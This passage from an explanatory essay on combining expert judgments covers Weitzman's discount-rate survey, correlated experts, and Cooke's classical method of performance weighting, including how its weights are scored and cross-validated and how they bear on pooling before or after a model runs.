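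The survey answers closely followed a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right tail. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, fitted this distribution to the positive answers and obtained rates of 4.00% for one year, 3.29% for 30 years, 2.41% for 100 years and 1.27% for 400 years. If Weitzman had averaged the rates first, he would have got a rate near 4% at every horizon. A pound due in 400 years is worth more than 50,000 times as much today at 1.27% as at 4%.

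Freeman and Groom argue that the right method depends on what the economists thought Weitzman was asking. He asked what "real interest rate" they thought should apply, which suggests a market forecast. But his question was about climate change, which might have led them to think about what people owe future generations.

If the answers are ethical judgments, surveying more economists shows the disagreement more clearly but doesn't reduce it. Freeman and Groom describe an economic model that supports averaging discount factors in this case. In the model, the experts trade with one another, the impatient ones consume more early on, and the patient ones largely determine the long-run rate. Other ways of settling ethical disagreements give different results. A majority vote, for example, could select the median rate.

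If the answers were forecasts, they were all estimates of the same quantity, the average risk-free interest rate over the next H years. With n independent and unbiased forecasts, each with error variance σ², Freeman and Groom's formula is

R(H) = r̄ − ½σ²H/n

where r̄ is the average answer. As in Baker and Olaleye's model, early pooling divides the effect of the errors by n. The uncertainty left after averaging still lowers the rate, but only slightly. The fitted gamma distribution has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so 2,160 independent forecasts would lower the 400-year rate by about 0.006 of a percentage point.

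### The effective number of experts

Economists read the same journals and use the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of experts, N. If all the experts' errors have the same variance and every pair has correlation c, then

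N = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

N can never exceed 1/c, however large the panel. With a correlation of 0.25, no panel is worth more than four independent experts, and with a correlation of 0.1, Weitzman's 2,160 economists are worth about ten. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, describes high dependence between experts as typical. Yet Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, notes that most mathematical pooling methods assume independence. In Baker and Olaleye's model, if the experts' general optimism has correlation c, early pooling divides the effect of that optimism by N instead of n.

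Analysts can sometimes estimate the dependence from the experts' responses, as Merrick, van Dorp and Singh did in a risk assessment of the Washington State ferries. Weitzman didn't ask the economists he surveyed how they reached their answers, so Freeman and Groom could not estimate the correlation and instead tried values of N from 1,000 down to 12. The table compares Weitzman's method with the N = 12 case and with a flat rate of 4%. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton.

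| | Weitzman's method | Forecasts, N = 12 | Flat 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-year rate, as a share of the short-term rate | 32% | 72% | 100% |
| Social cost of carbon, per ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 | $5.71 |
| Decommissioning old UK nuclear plants | £45.0 billion | £37.6 billion | £39.1 billion |
| The same costs, 50 years later | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion | £5.3 billion |

The social cost of carbon is three times as high under Weitzman's method as under the forecasting interpretation with N = 12. For nuclear plants, the difference is about 20%, but it grows to 175% if the same costs occur 50 years later.

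Twelve may not be a cautious lower limit for N. Freeman and Groom ranked the answers and assumed that the correlation between two economists weakens as their ranks move apart. Under that assumption, N falls to 12 only if neighbours in the ranking have a correlation of nearly 0.99. If all pairs had the same correlation, a value of 0.083 would reduce N to 12. At 0.5, N would be 2, and the rate would fall more steeply than in any of Freeman and Groom's forecasting cases.

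One person's answer can also combine an ethical judgment with a forecast. An economist might base a discount rate partly on a view about fairness and partly on a forecast of consumption growth. Freeman and Groom recommend a mixed approach for such answers, which again makes the curve flatter. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp and colleagues (2018) asked more than 200 experts about each component of the rate separately. An analyst could then average the growth forecasts and leave the ethical differences intact. The experts disagreed about procedures and values, but more than three quarters found a rate of 2% acceptable.

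*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) applies late pooling to the preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries. Calculating a social cost for each person and then averaging gives $30.5 per ton of carbon, while averaging the preferences first gives $5.4. People really do differ in how impatient they are, so there is good reason to keep these differences. But the researchers inferred each person's preferences from a short survey, and measurement errors would also spread the preferences out. Late pooling doesn't cancel such errors, and some of the difference between $5.4 and $30.5 may come from them.

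## How does Cooke's classical method weight experts, and what do its weights imply for the order?

Comparing experts with one another, as Olaleye did, can't show whether an unusually optimistic expert is biased or well informed. In Cooke's classical method, the analyst instead scores every expert's answers to the same seed questions against the true answers, then turns the scores into weights for a linear pool. Roger Cooke developed the method at Delft University of Technology, and *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2007) reviews 45 expert panels that used it. "Classical" refers to classical hypothesis testing, because the method treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the data support that hypothesis.

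### Choosing the seed questions

The analyst knows the answer to a seed question, or will soon know it, but the experts don't. For example, nobody can release a toxic gas to measure its spread 50 kilometres away, but unpublished measurements at one kilometre could supply seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, suggest asking experts in November about vaccination rates that will appear in an official report in December.

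Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, prefer seed questions that ask for predictions in the experts' own field. Their second choice is questions about existing but unpublished results from that field, or predictions in a neighbouring one. They advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Wrocław, because experts do no better than the public on them. They ask for at least ten seed questions in each field the panel covers. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the experts have up to 35 other questions.

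### Scoring ten answers

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how many true values fell in each interval and calculates

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here N is the number of seed questions, the s's are the observed shares, and the p's are the expected shares, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The sum in brackets is the relative information of the observed shares with respect to the expected ones, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. An empty interval contributes zero to the sum.

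Suppose expert A answers ten questions, and the numbers of true values falling in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The two outer intervals each contribute 0.1 × ln 2, and the two inner ones each 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45). The total is 0.0444, and multiplying it by 20 gives 0.89.

The analyst then compares this number with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. The expert's statistical accuracy score is 0.83, the probability that this distribution gives a value of at least 0.89. The score is a p-value, the approximate chance that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would do at least this badly through luck.

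| True values in each interval | 2N × relative information | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 4, 5, 1, 0 | 14.7 | 0.002 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect match would require half a true value in each tail. The expert in the last row is overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one. The expert with counts of 4, 5, 1 and 0 tends to estimate too high. An expert whose ranges never miss still scores 0.55, so ten questions do little to reveal ranges that are too wide.

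Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts whose answers to ten questions differ only in four medians. One expert's four medians are exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so this expert's counts for the four intervals are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score is 0.39. The other expert scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against ranking experts by such differences and suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, agrees that ten questions can identify only large differences.

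### Scoring how much an expert commits to

An expert could be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles, and the true value if it is known, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. The information score measures how far the expert's distribution is from a flat one over this background range:

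0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

where the r's are the shares of the background range that the expert's four intervals take up. If the answer is a percentage and the background range is 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Halving the width roughly doubles the score.

The score depends on how an expert spreads probability within the interval as well as on the interval's width. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, since one colleague with extreme answers widens the background range for everyone.

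Expressing a quantity as a doubling time instead of a growth rate can also change the information score, because a background distribution that is flat over growth rates is not flat over doubling times. The switch doesn't affect statistical accuracy, because the same true values fall in the same intervals. Converting metres to kilometres changes neither score. When answers span several orders of magnitude, analysts use a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale.

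### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information

if the accuracy score reaches a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. Accuracy dominates this product. Within a panel, accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three.

Suppose expert A has counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 and an average information score of 0.55. Expert B has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, and narrower ranges that give an average information score of 1.15. Multiplying accuracy by information gives 0.456 for A and 0.0021 for B, so even without a cut-off A gets 99.5% of the weight. If their accuracy scores had been equal, B would have received about two thirds.

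Small, uninformative differences in accuracy also affect the weights. If the two experts in Hanea and Nane's example had the same information score, the one with four perfect medians would get about half the other's weight.

The cut-off is there to encourage honesty. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts can maximise their expected score only by reporting what they believe. The product of accuracy and information has this property in the long run if there is a cut-off above zero, but the theory doesn't determine its value. Cooke describes three ways to choose it:

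- The optimised version tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off, pools the experts who reach it, and scores each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and information.
- The threshold version uses a conventional value, such as 0.05 or 0.01.
- The inclusive version sets the cut-off low enough to keep everyone. If the analyst does this after seeing the scores, the rule is no longer strictly proper.

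Cooke rejects the alternative of searching for whatever weights give the best-scoring pool, because those weights needn't reflect how well each expert did and experts might skew their answers to influence the outcome.

Cooke and Goossens's guide describes a study of how radioactive plumes disperse, in which eight experts answered 23 seed questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.0001 to 0.13. The optimised cut-off of 0.02 left three experts. Their products of accuracy and information were 0.161, 0.049 and 0.026, which would give fixed weights of about 68%, 21% and 11%, but the analysts let each expert's weight vary from question to question. The weighted pool had an accuracy score of 0.90, compared with 0.15 for an equal-weight pool of all eight. But the analysts had chosen the cut-off using the same 23 questions, so the comparison favours the weighted pool.

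### Global weights and item weights

Global weights use the expert's average information score across the seed questions, so each expert has the same weight for every question. Item weights, which the dispersion study used, depend on the expert's information score for the question being pooled, so an expert's weight varies between questions. An expert who gives a wide range for an unfamiliar input gets less weight on that input.

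Item weights may appeal to an analyst who trusts a chemist on concentrations and a dietician on diets, because an expert's weight can differ from input to input. The expert's accuracy score is the same for every input, so only the expert's confidence shifts the weight. This works if experts know which inputs they understand best. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that item weights improve on global ones as experts get more training.

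The two kinds of weight have different consequences for the order of pooling. With global weights, pooling before or after the model runs gives the same forecast, provided the analyst keeps each expert's inputs together. The earlier proof applies because global weights are fixed and the classical method uses a linear pool.

In the food example, expert A expected a concentration of 2 milligrams per kilogram and an intake of 0.1 kilograms a day, and expert B expected 10 and 0.3. The table shows the mean forecast in milligrams a day, assuming that these figures are the means of the experts' distributions and that each expert regards the two inputs as independent.

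| Weights | Joint or late pooling | Input-by-input pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Global: two thirds to A, one third to B | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| Global: 99.5% to A, 0.5% to B | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Item: two thirds to A for concentration, one third to A for amount | Not defined | 1.09 |

Input-by-input pooling separates one expert's concentration from the same expert's amount, even with global weights. With two experts, the gap between the two orders is proportional to the product of their weights, so it is largest when the weights are equal and nearly disappears when one expert has almost all the weight.

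Cooke notes that optimising the cut-off typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In a study of how fast particles settle in dry weather, one expert had an accuracy score of 0.52 and none of the other seven scored above 0.001, so the optimised pool gave that expert all the weight. Pooling before the model runs then gives the same forecast as pooling afterwards, but the forecast depends on one person. When Cooke and Goossens repeated the analysis without that expert, the pool's accuracy score fell to 0.05.

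Item weights cause a different problem, because they can give an expert different weights for different inputs. The last row of the table could arise if the experts were equally accurate, A's information score were twice B's for concentration, and B's were twice A's for amount. A would then get a weight of two thirds for concentration and one third for amount, but a mixture of whole experts must give A the same weight for both. Since the two experts' distributions differ for both inputs, no single weight reproduces both pooled distributions, and the item weights don't define a mixture of experts that the analyst could also apply to the forecasts.

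Item weights also don't determine how to combine the inputs. Drawing the two inputs independently gives a mean of 1.09. The computer could instead use A for both inputs in a third of the draws, B for both in another third, and A's concentration with B's amount in the rest. This keeps the same item weights but gives a mean of 1.27.

An analyst who pools late can still use a form of item weights by treating the output as the item. Each expert's weight is then the expert's accuracy score times the information score of their forecast. This gives one weight per expert, so joint pooling with those weights would produce the same forecast. But a model with several outputs would need a different set of weights for each, and no single pooled set of inputs could reproduce all the pooled forecasts.

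### When panels judge different inputs

Late pooling requires at least one expert who has judged every input. In large models, there may be no such person. During the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission studied the uncertainty in two models of nuclear accidents, which follow radioactive material through air, soil and food to its effects on health. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, list the panels:

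| Panel | Experts | Questions | Seed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 8 | 77 | 23 |
| Deposition | 8 | 87 | 14 dry, 19 wet |
| Deposited material and its doses | 10 | 505 | None |
| Food chain: animals | 9 | 80 | 8 |
| Food chain: plants and soil | 6 | 244 | 31 |
| Internal doses | 9 | 332 | 55 |
| Early health effects | 10 | 489 | 15 |
| Late health effects | 10 | 106 | 8 |
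| Countermeasures (Europe only) | 10 | 111 | None |

A specialist in plumes can't be expected to judge how caesium moves through a cow, so an analyst who wanted to run the model with one person's answers for each part would have to pick one expert from each panel. There are about 311 million ways to do that. If a computer ran the model for every combination and weighted each result by the product of the chosen experts' weights, the pooled forecast would be the same as if it had drawn an expert independently from each panel before every run. Late pooling over these combinations is therefore equivalent to early pooling.

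Similarly, if the four figures in the food example came from two chemists and two dieticians, equal weights would give a mean of 1.2. The original mean was 1.6 because one person gave both high figures, which can't happen with separate panels.

Inputs can still be paired within each panel if, for each draw, the computer picks one expert per panel and takes all of that panel's inputs from that expert. Each expert then needs a single weight within the panel, but the weights can differ between panels, based on each panel's own seed questions. Two of the nuclear panels had no seed questions, and the answers to the late health panel's seed questions depended on future data about survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. In the end, the project used equal weights for all the panels, which Goossens and Cooke attributed to "programmatic reasons".

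### Why the method's users usually pool inputs

Separate panels are one reason to pool inputs. Another is that the client often already has a model and wants to know how uncertain its inputs are. The approach in Cooke and Goossens's guide uses expert judgment to produce one pooled distribution for each input. Other analysts can reuse these distributions in different models.

The experts also don't have to know the client's model or believe in it. In the nuclear project, they judged only quantities that someone could in principle measure. When a model needed a coefficient that nobody could observe, analysts inferred it from the experts' answers. An expert who rejects the model might reasonably object to having a forecast computed from it and attributed to them.

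These reasons are weaker when every expert answers all the questions. In another nuclear elicitation, analysts calculated each expert's bottom-line estimates before combining them across experts. A review published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed this order because it keeps each expert's answers consistent and shows how much the experts vary.

### Asking about dependence

An analyst who pools inputs has to decide how those inputs depend on each other. Asking experts about every pair is impractical, since the dispersion panel's 77 questions alone make 2,926 pairs. Cooke and Goossens suggest looking for pairs that share an unknown influence. For example, how fast particles settle on a pasture depends on the species of grass, so if the species is unknown, the settling rates for two contaminants may both be high or both be low.

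If one uncertain quantity switches a process on or off, the expert can give a separate distribution for each case, for example for the corrosion rate of a buried pipe in each type of soil. For dependence that varies smoothly, the expert gives a conditional probability, such as the probability that the half-life of caesium in beef cattle is above the expert's median if its half-life in dairy cows turns out to be above the expert's median for cows. An answer of 0.5 means that learning one is above its median doesn't change the probability that the other is, and an answer of 1 means that whenever one is above its median, the other is too.

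The analyst converts the answer into a rank correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Many joint distributions fit the same answer, so the method uses the one that adds the least information beyond independence. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, warns that asking about too many pairs can easily produce correlations that no joint distribution could have. For example, an expert might say that X and Y almost always rise together, that Y and Z do too, and that X and Z almost always move in opposite directions.

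Experts also make mistakes specific to these questions. According to *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, people confuse the probability of X given Y with the probability of Y given X, and overestimate a conditional probability when they think one thing causes the other.

Pooling the answers takes more work because each expert's question refers to that expert's own medians. Cooke and Goossens use the following procedure:

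1. Pool the experts' distributions for each input with a linear pool, and find the pooled medians.
2. For each expert, calculate the probability that the first input is above its pooled median if the second is above its own.
3. Average these probabilities using the experts' weights.
4. Find the rank correlation that matches the average.

This procedure keeps the dependence the experts believe in, but it can lose the dependence created by their disagreement. Suppose one expert gives each input a 0.8 probability of being above its pooled median, the other gives each 0.2, and both regard the inputs as independent. Their probabilities that one input is above its median, given that the other is, are also 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights these average 0.5, so the pooled correlation is zero.

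The conditional probability in the joint pool is 0.68, as it was for the two hurdles. To match it, the analyst would have to apply Raiffa's rule in step 3, reweighting the experts by the probability each gave to the second input being high. Early pooling can therefore differ from late pooling even when the analyst has asked every expert about dependence.

### Do seed questions about inputs justify weights on outputs?

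The classical method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. Goossens and Cooke therefore want the two sets of questions to be as similar as possible. According to the 1999 guide, there is no direct proof of the method's assumption when the seed questions come from a neighbouring field, although more experienced people do score better on such questions.

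Pooling late requires no more confidence in the weights than joint pooling does, because the two give identical forecasts. Weights that are right for the experts' complete sets of inputs are therefore also right for their outputs. But seed questions test an expert's ranges for individual quantities, and a forecast also depends on how the expert's errors combine.

Suppose an expert gives normal distributions of equal width for ten costs and treats them as independent. Each 90% range contains the true cost 90% of the time, but when one cost is higher than expected, all the others are too, by the same amount. The expert's 90% range for the total would contain the true total only about 40% of the time. The expert could still have an excellent accuracy score if the seed questions came from ten unrelated projects.

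Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect that skill at one kind of judgment transfers to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging dependence. So weights based on percentiles are poor evidence about whose correlations to trust, whether the analyst pools the experts' inputs before running the model or runs it separately for each expert.

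An analyst can use a past case whose true output is known as a seed question. The experts judge the inputs for that case without knowing the outcome, and the analyst runs the model on each expert's inputs and scores the resulting forecasts. This tests each expert's ranges and beliefs about dependence together, but it also tests the model. If the model is wrong, an expert with accurate inputs may score lower than one whose errors happen to offset the model's.

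## How well do pooled expert judgments perform when checked?

Analysts can rarely compare a pooled judgment with the true value of the quantity the client cares about, so most of the evidence comes from seed questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. That test favours performance weights because it used the same questions that had set them.

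### Holding back some of the seed questions

For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke used cross-validation, which means setting the weights with some of the questions and scoring the pool on the rest. With ten seed questions, the procedure is:

1. Compute the experts' weights from eight of the questions.
2. Pool the experts' answers to the other two, once with those weights and once with equal weights.
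3. Multiply each pool's statistical accuracy by its information to get a combined score.
4. Repeat for all 45 ways of choosing the eight questions, then divide the average score with performance weights by the average score with equal weights.

A ratio above one means that performance weights did better. The 33 studies dated from 2006 to 2015, had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each, and covered subjects from melting ice sheets to sheep scab. The ratio was above one in 26 of them, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two kinds of weights were equally good. The geometric mean of the ratios was 1.44, well below the 3.36 that Colson and Cooke found when they scored the weights on the same questions used to set them. The ratios ranged from 0.44, for a panel on surgical procedures, to 7.5, for a panel on errors by flight crews.

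*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies, and the mean ratio rose to 1.63.

The gain from performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance-weighted pools had a lower mean accuracy score than equally weighted pools (0.43 against 0.54). But in the original 33 studies, their information scores were about twice as high, which corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide.

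Multiplying the accuracy and information scores can favour an overconfident pool when the test has only a few questions. On two questions, a pool with perfect percentiles would have an average accuracy score of 0.56. A pool whose 90% ranges contained the true value only 75% of the time would average 0.44, about a fifth less. If its information score were twice as high, its combined score would be much higher than the first pool's. The cross-validation results are therefore good evidence that performance weights give sharper distributions, but weaker evidence that an analyst can trust the tails, which matters when a model's output depends on whether an input passes a threshold.

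The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues computed weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. They conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any particular set of weights. A client who receives a forecast based on one expert should know that it might have relied on someone else if three of the seed questions had been different.

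### Pooled distributions and averaged best guesses

Some clients want only a single number for each input. The quickest way to get one is to average the experts' medians, so Cooke and colleagues used that equally weighted average as a benchmark. An early version of their work, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reported that three alternatives came "58%", "43%" and "29%" closer to the truth than the benchmark. These percentages are based on ratios of errors, so "58%" means that the benchmark's error was 1.58 times the alternative's, and the alternative reduced the error by 37%.

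| Single number used | Improvement, 2019 | Fall in error, 2019 | Improvement, 2020 | Fall in error, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 37% | 65% | 39% |
| Performance-weighted average of the medians | 43% | 30% | – | – |
| Median of the equal-weight distribution | 29% | 22% | 46% | 32% |

The performance weights in the table have an advantage because they were tested on the same questions used to set them. The equal-weight row is a cleaner comparison because it has no weights to fit. In that row, pooling whole distributions and then taking the median gave better point estimates than averaging the experts' medians. The figures changed noticeably between the two versions, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

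The two methods gave different answers to one seed question, which asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested by US inspectors were positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot, but in an equal-weight pool each expert contributes only 1/48 of the probability, however high the guess.

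Part of the advantage may therefore come from limiting the influence of extreme guesses, which doesn't require full distributions. In an example from the 2019 paper, two experts give lognormal distributions of equal width with medians of 1 and 9. The average of the medians is 5, and the median of the pool is 3. But 3 is also the geometric mean of 1 and 9, so an analyst could get it from the medians alone by averaging their logarithms. Cooke and colleagues didn't test the geometric mean or the median of the experts' medians.

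Averaged best guesses can be poor inputs to a model, even before the model's curvature adds further error. Even the better methods were far from precise. The performance-weighted median was within 10% of the truth on 94 of 569 questions, and the equal-weight median on 81.

### Quantile averaging on expert panels

Averaging every percentile (quantile averaging), instead of just the median, did badly on the same panels. Its accuracy score was below 0.05 in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine of those. The equal-weight linear pool scored below 0.05 in only one.

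That paper's supplement, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016), reports that quantile averages had the best combined score in four of the 33 studies. The averages had lower accuracy scores in studies with more seed questions, as one would expect if their ranges were too narrow and extra questions made this easier to detect.

Ecologists found a milder version of the problem. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues used 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Fifty-eight volunteers in eight groups answered by email, discussed their answers and then answered again. In the median group, quantile averaging gave 90% ranges that contained 77% of the true values. The linear pools gave wider ranges, which contained 85%.

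In the survey of economic forecasters that Lichtendahl and colleagues analysed, averaging quantiles worked better than averaging probabilities. This advantage may depend on how much the experts disagree. Economists forecasting next year's inflation from the same published data tend to give similar answers. On other panels, one expert's whole range can lie above another's, and averaging their quantiles produces a range whose width doesn't reflect the distance between them. An analyst who averages the quantiles of such a panel's inputs risks starting the simulation with ranges that are too narrow.

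### The dispute over out-of-sample gains

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether performance weights still help on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, computed the weights from the rest, and scored the pool on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to more of the early studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a sample of 28 but none in a sample of 40. However, Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's scores and those from the standard software.

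In reply, Cooke argued in *Response to discussants* (2008) that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight when the pool is tested on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin and two experts, who give heads probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and whose weights follow Raiffa's rule. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the pool gives tails a probability of 0.5. Removing one tail raises the first expert's weight to 0.8, and the pool then gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. Removing one head instead raises the second expert's weight to 0.8, and the pool gives the missing head the same low probability.

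The bias is real, but it doesn't account for all of the loss. An analyst who had seen only nine tosses of a fair coin would also favour one of the experts by luck, and would predict the tenth toss worse than someone who weighted the experts equally.

Cooke preferred to split the seed questions in half and use each half to predict the other. In 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. In the study of radioactive plumes, the weighted pool had scored 0.90 for accuracy before the split, against 0.15 for the equal-weight pool. After the split, both pools scored 0.52 on the first half of the questions, and the weighted pool scored 0.08 against 0.02 on the second. Most of its apparent gain in accuracy disappeared, although it still gave more information. In a related study of how rain deposits particles, one weighted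 pool scored 0.0001 and the equal-weight pool scored 0.11.

Eggstaff and colleagues later tested every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. The true value was also closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions, though these reuse the same questions many times and so amount to far fewer independent tests. The comparison of medians is useful because it doesn't depend on the classical method's own scores. An earlier test that Cooke cites had found no significant difference in how close the medians were to the truth.

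Bolger and Rowe reopened the argument in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015). They consider ten seed questions too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, according to Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke objected, in a 2015 reply with the same title as their paper, that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter.

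Performance weights can help without ranking every expert correctly. Ten questions can identify only large differences in accuracy, but on many panels the best and worst accuracy scores differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Colson and Cooke found that the advantage of performance weights depended most on the best expert's accuracy. The mean ratio was 1.54 when the best expert's score was above 0.05 and 1.14 otherwise.

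Writing seed questions also takes time. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the reef that monitoring would answer within three to six months, even though the reef is heavily monitored. They also warn that experts working remotely may find the data the analyst used for the answers. In the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best questions took longer than writing them. Cooke and colleagues think the effort of finding seed questions is also useful because it forces the analyst to define the main questions clearly.

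### The random expert test

Equal weights would be a natural choice if experts differed only by luck, for instance because one was tired or happened to get harder questions. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. To test it, they randomly reassigned each panel's answers among its members, separately for each seed question, and then scored the resulting scrambled experts. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

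If the differences were luck, a panel's average accuracy score should exceed those of 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The panels' best scores, worst scores and spread of scores were also strong evidence against luck. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

They also argue that anyone who thinks equal weights are at least as good as performance weights must accept the random expert hypothesis, so the test counts against equal weights. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in lasting ways even when a short list of seed questions doesn't identify the better ones well enough for performance weights to help. The test also can't distinguish skill from anything else that affects a person's answers throughout a session, such as misunderstanding the instructions.

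The test is relevant to whether to pool before or after a model runs, though its designers don't discuss this. Scrambling combines one expert's answer to one question with another expert's answer to the next, as input-by-input pooling does with the inputs to a model. The results show that reliable ranges tend to come from the same people, and scrambling separates those people's answers. But accuracy scores fall whether an expert's estimates are too high or too low, so they don't show whether someone who is too high on one input is usually too high on the next, as Baker and Olaleye's argument for early pooling requires.

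### Experts who discuss their answers

Discussion can also improve a panel's answers. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, studied 150 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011. They gave probabilities for events such as the release of a jailed Kurdish leader by a certain date. Working in groups of about ten, participants saw each other's estimates, discussed them, and then answered again in private. Most of those who changed their minds moved towards the actual outcome.

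The study had no group that answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. Participants who posted more comments and sources had better scores, but they may have been more interested and better informed.

Each year after the first, the organisers put the previous year's best forecasters in one group, and that group beat the others. In the year with enough data to compute classical weights, using them within the top group helped slightly, but neither this gain nor the top group's lead over the others was statistically significant that year. Hanea and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the width of people's ranges and their accuracy. This is a reason for caution about item weights, which are higher for people who give narrower ranges.

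Williams and colleagues compared the classical method with SHELF. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions alone and then in a SHELF session. The researchers computed the classical weights for each question from the other nine. In the table, lower is better for the first two scores and higher for the third.

| Method | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
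|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The classical method had the best medians, and SHELF had the best distributions on the other two scores. But SHELF had an advantage, because the specialists were seeing the questions for the second time and had access to their colleagues' anonymous answers. With three people and ten questions, the study is too small to show which method is better.

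Discussion and weighting dealt with the same possible mistake differently. One specialist gave very different answers from the others on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. The classical method gave this person no weight for the clinical trial's inputs, but would have given them the largest weight, 0.45, without those four questions. In the SHELF session, the specialist's views moved closer to the others', so the panel could correct a possible misunderstanding and still use the person's knowledge.

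### No test of both orders

These studies all score pooled answers to the questions that the experts answered. None tests whether pooling the experts' inputs before running a model or pooling the forecasts afterwards comes closer to the real outcome. Olaleye's simulation did compare the two methods, but it checked them against computer-generated values.

Even excellent scores on individual seed questions can't show whether to keep each expert's inputs together, or whether to pool before or after the model runs. With a linear pool and fixed weights, pooling the inputs jointly gives the same distribution for any one input as pooling them separately.

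Cooke has published the data from these panels, so a researcher could try a rough test, for example by multiplying each expert's answers to two seed questions, pooling before and after the multiplication, and comparing the results with the product of the true answers. The researcher would have to assume that each expert regarded the two quantities as independent, and the product of two seed answers might behave differently from the output of a real model.

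## What if experts know more about the outcome than about the inputs?

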